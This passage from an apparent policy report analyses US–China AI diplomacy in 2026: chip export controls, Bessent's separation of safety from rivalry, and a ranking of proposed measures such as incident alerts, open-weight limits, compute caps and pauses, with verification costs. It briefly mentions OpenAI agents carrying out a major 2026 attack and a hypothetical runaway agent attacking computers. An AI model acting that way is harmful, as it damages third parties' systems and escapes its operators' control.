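| October 2022 | Licences for the most powerful AI chips and the tools to make advanced chips | Complaint to the World Trade Organization |
| October 2023 | Extension to the chips Nvidia had adapted for China, and to about 40 countries in all | Permits for graphite exports |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-speed memory and on 140 more companies and organisations | Ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
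| January 2025 | Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, with limits for most of the world, which the government never enforced | Protest |
| April to August 2025 | A licence requirement for Nvidia's H20, then permission to sell it for a 15% share of the revenue | Questions to Nvidia about security, and pressure on companies not to buy |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | Permission to sell the stronger H200, for a 25% share | Few orders |
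| November 2026 | Limits on renting chips in other countries | Objections and a threat of countermeasures |

Bessent said in November that the H200, from Nvidia's second-best class of chip, was still the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence. He attributed the "paucity of orders" to China's efforts to build its own chips, which he thought were probably many years behind. Beijing has also pushed Chinese companies towards domestic suppliers, so the low number of orders doesn't show that they have enough computing power.

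Until November a Chinese company could avoid the controls legally by renting chips in a third country. The new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will provide large amounts of computing power to a company headquartered in China, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule also covers these companies' foreign subsidiaries and customers that train models on their behalf. Data centres that already serve them have 90 days to obtain a licence.

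The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or roughly 15,800 TPP. The limit is therefore about 750 H100s, the figure that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) took from the technology site TechCrunch.

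That is very little computing power by the standards of leading developers. The Chinese company DeepSeek said it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 Nvidia chips in about two months. On 750 similar chips, the same run would take about five months, and a model that needed 50 times as much computing would take about 20 years. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 chips into China by the end of 2025, almost 900 times the limit, so the new rule does not affect a large part of China's supply.

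The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because officials think dealers there may pass chips on to China. It exempts American companies' chips in those countries if someone reports the shipments. The data-centre restriction does not cover commercial recommendation systems for online shops and social media, so the government mainly wanted to limit building and running powerful models. Officials will judge licence applications case by case, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026).

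Domestic politics may explain the timing. Days earlier, Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over a relationship with a Chinese businesswoman whom American security services suspect of spying. China's foreign ministry calls the accusation groundless. Trump's cabinet was also divided over selling chips to China. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had favoured it, while Bessent was more hawkish. KJZZ reported that Trump said on 20 November that he wanted China to have only "older chips" and would accept selling none, although China would then make its own.

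The Chinese foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rule, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the two sides could not settle the matter. Its suspension of the export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony was due to expire at the end of November, which gave it an easy way to retaliate.

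### Bessent's two subjects

A CNBC interviewer asked Bessent how the United States could try to beat China while also working with it to limit military AI. In a passage Frudd quotes, Bessent answered that these were "two very different" matters. He said America must stay ahead in the race, but "there's nothing to do with competition" in agreeing that a person must be involved before a major operation. Few officials have stated the case for separating AI risk from the rivalry so directly.

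He is right about the weak version of the rule. If neither government wants a machine to start a war, both benefit from saying so and neither falls behind. His argument does not work for the strong version, because requiring approval for every attack can put an army at a disadvantage against a rival that doesn't require it.

Bessent also applied the distinction to only one rule. On misuse, he said that Chinese models were behind any AI attack one sees and that the best protection was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. OpenAI's agents carried out the best-known attack of 2026, so his claim about the source is wrong unless he meant only deliberate attacks. In May he had said that the AI talks were possible only because America was ahead. He therefore separates one small agreement from the race but makes the rest of AI safety depend on winning it.

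Bessent's department worked on both the AI talks and the chip controls. The Commerce Department said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the November chip rule and directed its drafting. Bessent, who was in charge of the AI dialogue, thus spent the weeks before Shenzhen preparing both to cooperate with China on safety and to cut off some of its computing power. This is some evidence that an American official can keep the two apart, but it also gives Chinese officials good reason to doubt his motives.

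Trump described the stakes differently, telling reporters on the day of Bessent's interview, "Whoever wins SI wins." As in the worked race game, a president who believes that winning AI means winning everything will take a lot of risk before agreeing to a limit.

After the summit, Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but that he would not accept rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". He was more hostile to regulation in his speech to the Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. According to Interfax-Ukraine, he said the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation, or anything else that could control or hold back SI.

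Trump's statements are easier to reconcile if he mainly objects to international bodies. He said the guardrails would be for "the two of us", and Kratsios also accepted dialogue while rejecting global governance. Xi wants a wider arrangement, and called for cooperation on safety at the same gathering where Trump rejected global rules, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported. A bilateral agreement would suit Washington better, because China could not use it to gather support from other countries.

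Beijing does not seem much keener than Washington to slow down. Chinese diplomats had floated a pause before, but the official accounts of the 2026 summits refer to human control and safety risks, and Guo put development ahead of governance. It is unconfirmed whether Beijing has formally turned down the slowdown Amodei called for in September. Many Chinese commentators expect American curbs to push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency, so they would probably see a slowdown proposed by an American company as another curb.

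### Separation, or agreement where nothing is at stake

The two governments placed no limit on the size of training runs, the release of powerful models or the use of AI to choose targets, and neither accepted inspections. Trump urged Americans to welcome more data centres at the press conference where he announced the guardrails. At their first three-way meeting, in Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Putin agreed only to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks.

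All the 2026 results could therefore be agreements that require neither government to give anything up, as sceptics said of the 2024 statement. Exchanging testing practices would better show whether the two governments will make real sacrifices, since it might reveal how a country's developers find dangerous abilities in their models. So would the strong version of the military rule, because both armed forces are buying drones in large numbers. Neither government has yet publicly carried out either measure, so nobody can say whether they would.

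There is better evidence that the talks can continue despite disputes over export controls. At the 2024 talks in Geneva, Chinese officials repeatedly raised the controls. In November 2026 Washington tightened them three days before the summit, and Xi still agreed to coordinate on AI safety. Beijing's threats concerned trade, and it did not suspend the AI dialogue or the incident channel. The talks have therefore been separable in politics so far. They have not tested separability in effect, because they have not restrained either country.

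### Whether warm relations explain it

The cooperation may have come less from a shared fear of AI than from the two presidents' wish to get along and their need for something convenient to announce. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Xi met Trump at the airport on 18 November, a welcome he had given no other foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Trump told him the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge".

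Beijing also had a practical reason to be friendly. Alicia Garcia Herrero, chief Asia-Pacific economist at the bank Natixis, said in a Bloomberg report that The Straits Times republished that Trump was Xi's best option for stopping a spiral of new export controls. Republicans had just lost control of Congress, and Democrats were promising to press for stricter chip rules. In that position, Beijing might agree to human control of AI mainly to please Trump.

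The timing only partly supports this explanation. Relations had improved by the summit in Busan in October 2025, but the governments did not agree to official talks on AI until May 2026, after the alarm over Mythos. Biden and Xi reached their nuclear statement in 2024, when relations were cooler. So friendship between presidents seems neither necessary nor sufficient for such agreements, though it probably helped to produce three summits in one year, and officials have to prepare results for a summit. Trump also had a domestic reason to talk about guardrails, since a series of technology outages had recently led him to replace the White House cyber director.

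Friendlier relations did not prevent the chip rule. If they were shaping policy, they should have had some effect on chip controls, the issue Beijing cares about most. Zhu Feng, an international relations scholar at Nanjing University, called the Shenzhen meeting the friendliest of the year but did not expect it to change America's choice to compete.

China's past behaviour suggests that the AI talks could still end abruptly. In August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, Beijing cancelled several military meetings with the United States and suspended climate talks, even though climate change threatened both countries.

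### Towards Miami

Trump and Xi may meet again at the summit of the Group of 20 (G20) large economies in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump told Fox News that Xi planned to attend, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). According to myportal.gr's *Τραμπ*, Trump said on 4 December only that China would be represented in some way.

The summit is unlikely to produce rules for AI, because the United States, its host, has asked the G20 not to govern the technology. As early as July, sources described the event as a backdrop for a meeting between the two presidents (Patrick, 2026, *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*). Their officials still have to settle tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction and the future of the trade truce, which ends on 10 January 2027. No published plan for Miami mentions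 the guardrails.

If the truce lapses, or if the new Congress forces tighter chip controls, officials in both countries will have to decide whether to continue the AI dialogue. A warning sent through the incident channel during a trade war would be much stronger evidence that AI risk can be separated from the rivalry than the announcements of 2026, which all came while the two presidents were on good terms.

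## Proposed measures sorted by their effect on the US–China balance

The United States and China have so far agreed only on measures that take little from either of them. Researchers and campaigners have proposed many more, from common safety tests to a halt in building the most powerful models. Four questions help to show whether a measure is separable in effect:

- Does it slow the leader or the follower more? American models are ahead, so a limit on the best models takes more from American companies, while a limit on copying takes more from Chinese ones.
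- Does it leak useful knowledge? An engineer who explains how a model failed may teach a rival to build a better one.
- How intrusive must checking be? Anyone can see that a company has published a model. To find out how the company trained it, an inspector has to enter its data centres and perhaps question its staff.
- What does a cheater gain? A government that hides an embarrassing accident gains little, but one that secretly trains a much stronger model during a pause might gain a lead that nobody can reverse.

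The table lists the measures roughly from easiest to hardest to separate from the rivalry. The answers are judgements and assume that American models stay several months ahead.

| Measure | Slows the leader or the follower more? | Useful knowledge it leaks | How intrusive checking must be | What a cheater gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident alerts | Neither | Some, about what went wrong | Nobody can check a rival's silence | Less embarrassment |
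| Human control of nuclear launch | Neither | None, if nobody inspects | More than either side would allow | Little |
| Shared test methods, private results | Neither | Little, if testers keep their best tricks secret | Light | Little |
| Safeguards against biological and cyber misuse | Both a little | Some, if testers share dangerous details | Light for models that companies sell to the public | A few more customers |
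| Protection of model weights | The follower | Little, if the two sides share only standards | Light, since each wants to protect its own | A copy of the rival's best model |
| Shared test results | The leader, slightly | A lot | Heavy: the other side may need to run the model | Surprise, by hiding a strong model |
| Limits on open weights | The follower | None | Almost none, because publication is visible | Users and influence abroad |
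| Cap on computing power | The leader under an equal ceiling; disputed under a freeze | Some, about chips and data centres | Heavy: tracing chips, inspecting data centres | A stronger model |
| Pause on frontier or self-improving systems | The leader, though the follower fears staying second | A lot | Heaviest: data centres, software and researchers | Possibly a decisive strategic advantage |

### Measures that take little from either country

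Alerting another country to an AI incident does not slow either country's research. The country sending the alert gives up some secrecy, but it can say which computers a runaway agent is attacking without explaining how it trained the agent. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), 22 researchers at Western universities and institutes, suggest in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that countries begin with a common definition of an incident. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be to report and who should receive the report. Washington and Beijing announced their alert channel in September 2026 but did not publish any of these details.

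The 2024 pledge to keep people in charge of nuclear launches includes no way to verify compliance. That matters little as long as neither government wants to break it, but it would matter a great deal if the pledge covered every drone strike.

The two countries could also agree on how to test models without sharing the results. *America and China are weighing co-operation and competition* places this option between dialogue and a formal agreement to share results. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student's prize essay, points out that engineers from both countries already draft standards together in an international committee, SC 42. The essay compares this with commercial aviation, where technicians agreed on how to measure dangers before governments agreed on what to do about them.

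If laboratories in both countries ran the same test of whether a model can plan a cyberattack, a Chinese official would understand an American company's warning. But if each side keeps its results private, neither learns whether the other has built something dangerous. Bucknall and colleagues note that states and companies have used international standard-setting to favour their own industries, so even shared testing could lead to a quarrel about whose tests to adopt.

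### When a safety method also improves a model

Bucknall and colleagues considered four ways joint safety research could backfire. It could advance AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival in particular, expose other secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by planting a hidden flaw in shared software. They judged that rivals could more easily share research on verification and written safety procedures than work on computing infrastructure or model evaluation methods.

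Verification research looks for ways to confirm claims, such as a developer's statement of how much computing power it used to train a model. This rarely improves the model, because the developer already knows the facts being confirmed, and both governments are more likely to trust a tool they built together. The main danger is that one side builds in a weakness that lets it fake compliance later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the code and paying outsiders to find such flaws. Written procedures are even easier to cooperate on, because they mostly record what both sides know.

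Methods that make a model both safer and more capable are hard to sort. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. RLHF is one of the main ways to stop a model from giving harmful answers, but it also makes the model better at following instructions, which customers pay for. A country that taught its rival a better version of RLHF would also be helping it build a better product.

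Evaluation raises the same problem. To find the worst a model can do, testers have to draw out its full ability, and the techniques for doing this can also improve ordinary performance. Researchers found that telling models to "think step by step" made them much better at many tasks, and some developers now build the instruction into their models. Even a test without such techniques may help a rival that wants the dangerous ability, because it gives the rival a score to improve.

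Sharing test results is much more sensitive than sharing test methods. A Chinese laboratory that learned that an American model could find a certain kind of software flaw would know that this was possible, and the details might show how. The country that is ahead has more of this information to reveal. Jeffrey Ding similarly says in *America and China are weighing co-operation and competition* that data for monitoring safety is hard to tell apart from data that matters for development. The two countries could start with results on subjects such as bias or false statements, which Bucknall and colleagues consider less sensitive, but those are not the dangers that most worry either government.

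### Protecting model weights and preventing misuse

Both countries want to keep the weights of powerful models away from terrorists, but American companies also want to keep them away from China. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* defends a scenario in which China tries to catch up by stealing American algorithms and finished weights, and fails only because it lacks computing power. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on the American writer Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a Chinese strategy of "fast follow", in which smuggled chips and stolen advances keep China one or two years behind the United States instead of four or five. These are American guesses about Chinese plans, but if they are even partly right, better security would hurt China more than the United States.

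With better security, the leader could also lose less of its lead by holding back. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped work. Catching up takes longer than six months because the follower makes most of its progress by learning from the leader, and there is less to learn as the gap closes. If security measures halved the rate of this learning, catching up would take about 15 months. Gan took the 12-month figure from the AI Futures Project as an assumption, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

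Each country can protect its own weights without an agreement. Bucknall and colleagues think the two countries could share general standards, such as encryption methods or ways for a third party to confirm that a laboratory is secure without seeing the weights. A promise not to steal weights would be harder to keep. In 2015 Obama and Xi promised not to hack companies for commercial secrets, and American officials later accused China of breaking the promise.

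Safeguards against misuse affect the two countries more evenly. If every developer made its models refuse to help design a pathogen, both countries would be safer and their developers would lose few customers. An inspector abroad can check a publicly sold model by asking it forbidden questions. Writing the test is difficult, because listing what a model must not reveal about a pathogen may require revealing it. Governments could agree to require developers to run such tests and let each country write its own questions.

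Cyber safeguards are harder to agree on, because both governments' intelligence services look for the same software flaws that criminals do. Neither government would give up using Mythos, or a Chinese equivalent, for its own purposes. An agreement could require companies to refuse to help a stranger hack a bank, but it would not cover the state hackers each country probably fears most.

### Limits on open weights

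Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run the model privately and train away its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the weights. A rule against publishing the weights of dangerous models would therefore help prevent misuse. It would also be the easiest limit to check, because a company cannot publish a model secretly.

A ban on publishing model weights would affect Chinese developers more than American ones. Most Chinese developers publish their weights, whereas the leading American companies mainly sell access to models they keep on their own computers. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B is one exception. A Chinese official could reasonably see the ban as trade protection, even if the American who proposed it was worried only about pathogens.

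Pairing the ban with mandatory testing of closed models could make it acceptable to both countries. Suppose each rule makes each country safer by 3 units, but the ban on open release also sets China back by 4 units and the United States by 1, while the testing rule does the reverse. The ban alone would leave China 1 unit worse off, and the testing rule alone would leave the United States 1 unit worse off, but the two together would leave each country 1 unit better off. However, the testing rule needs more checking than the ban. Everyone could see whether China was complying with the ban, but China would partly have to trust that the United States was complying with the testing rule.

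The effect on the balance also depends on which models the rule covers. If it covered only models that could seriously help someone make a biological weapon, it might not affect any Chinese model published today, and Beijing would have its own reasons to keep such a model from terrorists. A rule against publishing any leading model would affect Chinese companies immediately.

### A cap that both sides could call a defeat

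A cap on the computing power used in one training run is probably the easiest limit on development to check, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025; republished in conference proceedings in July 2026) contains a draft treaty built around such a cap. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that fears superintelligence could cause human extinction and thinks developers are not on track to make it safe. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored buildings.

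At full speed, 16 of these chips would take about two years to reach the computing limit. Under the American rule of November 2026, a data centre may provide about 750 of them to a Chinese company without a licence, and that many would reach the limit in about 16 days. By Scher and colleagues' figures, training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the limit.

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would put the United States and China in charge of a joint council and let each use its own intelligence services to check the other. They admit that the treaty "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI" and that inspections could leak secrets. They accept this because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction intolerable. That argument will persuade only governments that believe the chance is that high. China might also object, because the treaty would let people keep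 using existing models, and the best of those are American.

Both countries can see the same cap on training runs as a loss because each compares it with a different future. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the largest American training run uses 10 units of computing power and the largest Chinese run uses 3. An American official expects these figures to reach 40 and 12 in two years, which would widen the American lead from 7 to 28. A Chinese official expects both to reach 40. A freeze at today's sizes would keep the gap at 7, so the American would see it as giving up 21 units of future lead, and the Chinese official would see it as turning a future tie into a lasting gap. Both could refuse the freeze, although their forecasts can't both be right. An equal ceiling of 10 would suit China better, since its developers could keep scaling up until they reached it, but it would suit the United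 States even less.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends that such a cap last for a fixed period, during which a new organisation works out when it would be safe to raise the limit. Finke expects models to keep improving under the cap through better data and algorithms. If the period simply expired, companies would spend its last months getting ready to race. Any country could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a leading-edge data centre so far took about four months. That is shorter than the ABM Treaty's six months, and a government that planned to leave could prepare quietly before giving notice.

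*The Closing Window* (2026) recommends a smaller first step, in which the two governments tell each other where their major data centres are and how capable their unreleased models have become. The locations would reveal little that satellites can't already see, although a complete list would be useful to a government planning sabotage. The reports on unreleased models would reveal much more, and the country in the lead would have more to report.

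### Pausing the frontier

A pause would stop work on the most powerful models, or at least on systems that improve themselves by doing AI research. The student essay in China Focus presents three "red lines" as modest: bans on self-improvement without human approval, on helping to design weapons of mass destruction, and on autonomous cyberattacks. By the four tests, the first is by far the most demanding. Companies already use AI to write much of the code for new models, so an inspector would have to examine daily work inside laboratories to decide whether people had really approved it.

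Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit group whose members include the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published Plan A, which would delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Gan's summary, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race and pause in 2035, when models have reached the level of top human experts. Before the pause, both countries raise a shared limit on capabilities at the same pace, and their companies train models below it.

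Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a sympathetic account by Alexander, who helped with the project's writing, describes how the US and China would monitor each other. They would jointly control where factories send new chips, trace existing ones, and move all of them to data centres that the other country can audit. The project estimates that inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret programme using the rest would need more than a decade to win a decisive advantage. The 98.5% figure looks optimistic given Epoch AI's very wide range for the number of chips smuggled into China, although inspectors with access to sales records would do better than Epoch AI.

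Plan A would win China over with what Alexander calls an "enforced tie", which is better for China than losing. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, sees this as the plan's main weakness, because it offers China access to algorithms and time to catch up, the terms Washington is most likely to reject. If the United States kept a decisive lead instead, Friedman argues, Beijing would see the deal as containment.

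China may not want the tie either. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that China already leads in batteries, electric cars, industrial robots and electricity, and may not believe that a few months' lag in AI will ruin it. One of Plan A's authors replied that this would weaken China's reason to sign but strengthen America's, since the side falling behind generally wants a deal more.

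The critique also objects that Plan A does not say how the two governments would settle disputes about what to ban. If talks failed, each could destroy the other's AI computing power and expect the same in return. The country whose economy depended less on AI would lose less, so it might be tempted to use the threat in disputes unrelated to safety.

Gan calculates how much checking a pause would need. In an invented example, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if its rival doesn't find out in time, and 1 if it does, because the rival then starts racing again. If q is the chance of being caught in time, cheating pays no better than complying when:

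3.2 − 2.2q = 2.5

The solution is about 32%, so monitors would not need to be certain of catching a cheat in order to deter one.

Good monitoring costs more when there is less time to react. In Gan's example, it costs each country about 10.3 divided by w, where w is the number of months a cheat needs to catch the paused leader. At the start w is 12 and the cost is 0.86, well below the 1.5 that each country gains by pausing together. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret programme launched later would move faster. After two years w has fallen to 5.7 and the cost has risen to 1.8, although neither country's models have changed. The cost exceeds the gain after about 19 months, but Plan A's pause would last five years.

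In Gan's example, halving the cost of monitoring would keep the agreement going until about month 32, and a verified promise to do equal amounts of safety research would keep it going until about month 25. The payoffs are guesses, and Gan counts the money spent on monitoring but not the secrets inspectors might learn. Coe and Vaynman think those secrets are the main reason arms control is rare, so a real pause could be harder to sustain than the example suggests.

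Inspectors would also need to check research that uses few chips. Scher and colleagues suggest interviews and whistleblower protection. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores other methods but warns that people could misuse them and that publishing them could help evaders.

### The case for talking without signing

The R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, published *AI Dialogue with China* a week before the Beijing summit of May 2026. The paper supports talks, crisis channels and voluntary norms but opposes binding commitments. It argues that a treaty holds back the country that honours it and helps the one that doesn't, and that with AI nobody could tell which country was complying.

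Its examples are two treaties that failed in different ways. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited their battleships by tonnage. Japan announced in 1934 that it was leaving and began to build freely, while the others had spent years designing their fleets around the limits. The Soviet Union never left the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 but secretly violated it, and the countries that complied did not anticipate this. On this argument, an AI treaty could fail in either way because "there is no equivalent of naval tonnage in the AI domain."

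The naval example supports the R Street Institute's argument less than it seems to. Japan had to give two years' notice before leaving the treaty, so the other powers had time to respond. Until 1934 Congress had not paid for all the ships the treaty allowed, so the treaty was not the main reason for American weakness. The ratio in battleships was five each for the United States and Britain to three for Japan, and many Japanese officers resented the lower limit, as a Chinese official might resent a freeze on AI. But the argument is stronger for AI in one respect, because a battleship took years to build, whereas in Gan's example a cheat might need less than six months to overtake a paused rival.

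The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, so it is weak evidence about treaties that include them, such as Scher and colleagues' draft. It also did not require the United States to give up a programme it wanted to keep, whereas an AI pause would.

Computing power is a partial substitute for the tonnage that the R Street Institute says AI lacks. Inspectors can count chips and measure a data centre's electricity use, though they can't measure a model's abilities as easily. The institute's objection is therefore strongest against limits on research or capabilities and weakest against a cap on very large training runs.

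Gan's 32% chance of detection suggests that imperfect checking can be good enough, but the same example also partly supports the R Street Institute. A country that cheated anyway would go undetected 68% of the time. To cut that to 10%, each country would have to spend about 5.2 on monitoring from the start, more than three times what it gains from the pause. A government that feared a decisive breakthrough would hardly accept a one-in-three chance of catching a cheater.

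The R Street Institute says little about what happens without a treaty. Its advice is sensible if racing carries only a small risk of catastrophe, but if the risk is serious, as in the race game, an American lead doesn't remove it, and an imperfect limit may still be the better choice. Sullivan takes a middle position. He wants official talks at once, even modest ones, but notes that the nuclear powers needed years to develop export controls and verification methods.

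The R Street Institute also warns that finance officials such as Bessent may accept measurable commitments because they look like achievements at a summit. So far they have not, as the 2026 agreements contain nothing measurable.

### How a measure can change category

A measure that is easy to separate from the rivalry today may not stay that way. Washington gives up more by pausing when the American lead is wide, but a pause is harder to police when the lead is narrow. In Gan's example, a follower six months behind could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12 if it had as many chips as the leader. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and at the original monitoring cost the two countries could never agree. As its lead narrows, the United States may therefore become more willing to accept a pause but less able to verify compliance.

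Rising capabilities affect these measures differently. Few officials would object to an open model that can only write essays. Once open models can help design pathogens, Beijing has a stronger reason of its own to restrict them, and a rule restricting them becomes more like a shared safeguard against misuse. Sharing test results may instead become more tied to the rivalry, because a rival can learn more from the results as models become more capable.

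Computing caps could become impossible to check. Alexander warns that if better algorithms and chips ever let someone train a dangerous model on the equipment of a university laboratory, either country could hide the training anywhere. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to ban missiles with several warheads before such a ban became too hard to check. Even while computing caps could still be checked, a cap set at 10²⁴ operations would permit more capable models each year. The two governments would have to lower it repeatedly, and each time they would argue again about which country was losing more.

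Better technology could also make checking less intrusive. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, wants the American government to fund research on verification and coordinate construction of a data centre whose work outsiders could fully verify. It also wants tighter controls on chip-making equipment, and wants intelligence agencies to develop ways to monitor foreign computing power without permission. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, which summarises the programme, presents a longer American lead as a way to buy time and gain leverage. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published on the day Trump met Xi in Beijing, likewise called it essential for the United States and its allies to stay ahead.

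Some of these measures work against each other. A verifiable data centre would make a cap easier for both countries to accept, because inspectors would learn less about anything other than compliance. Tighter equipment controls would give the United States more time, but they would also give Chinese officials more reason to think a cap was meant to keep China in second place. The United States might then have the tools to check an agreement that China was no longer willing to sign.
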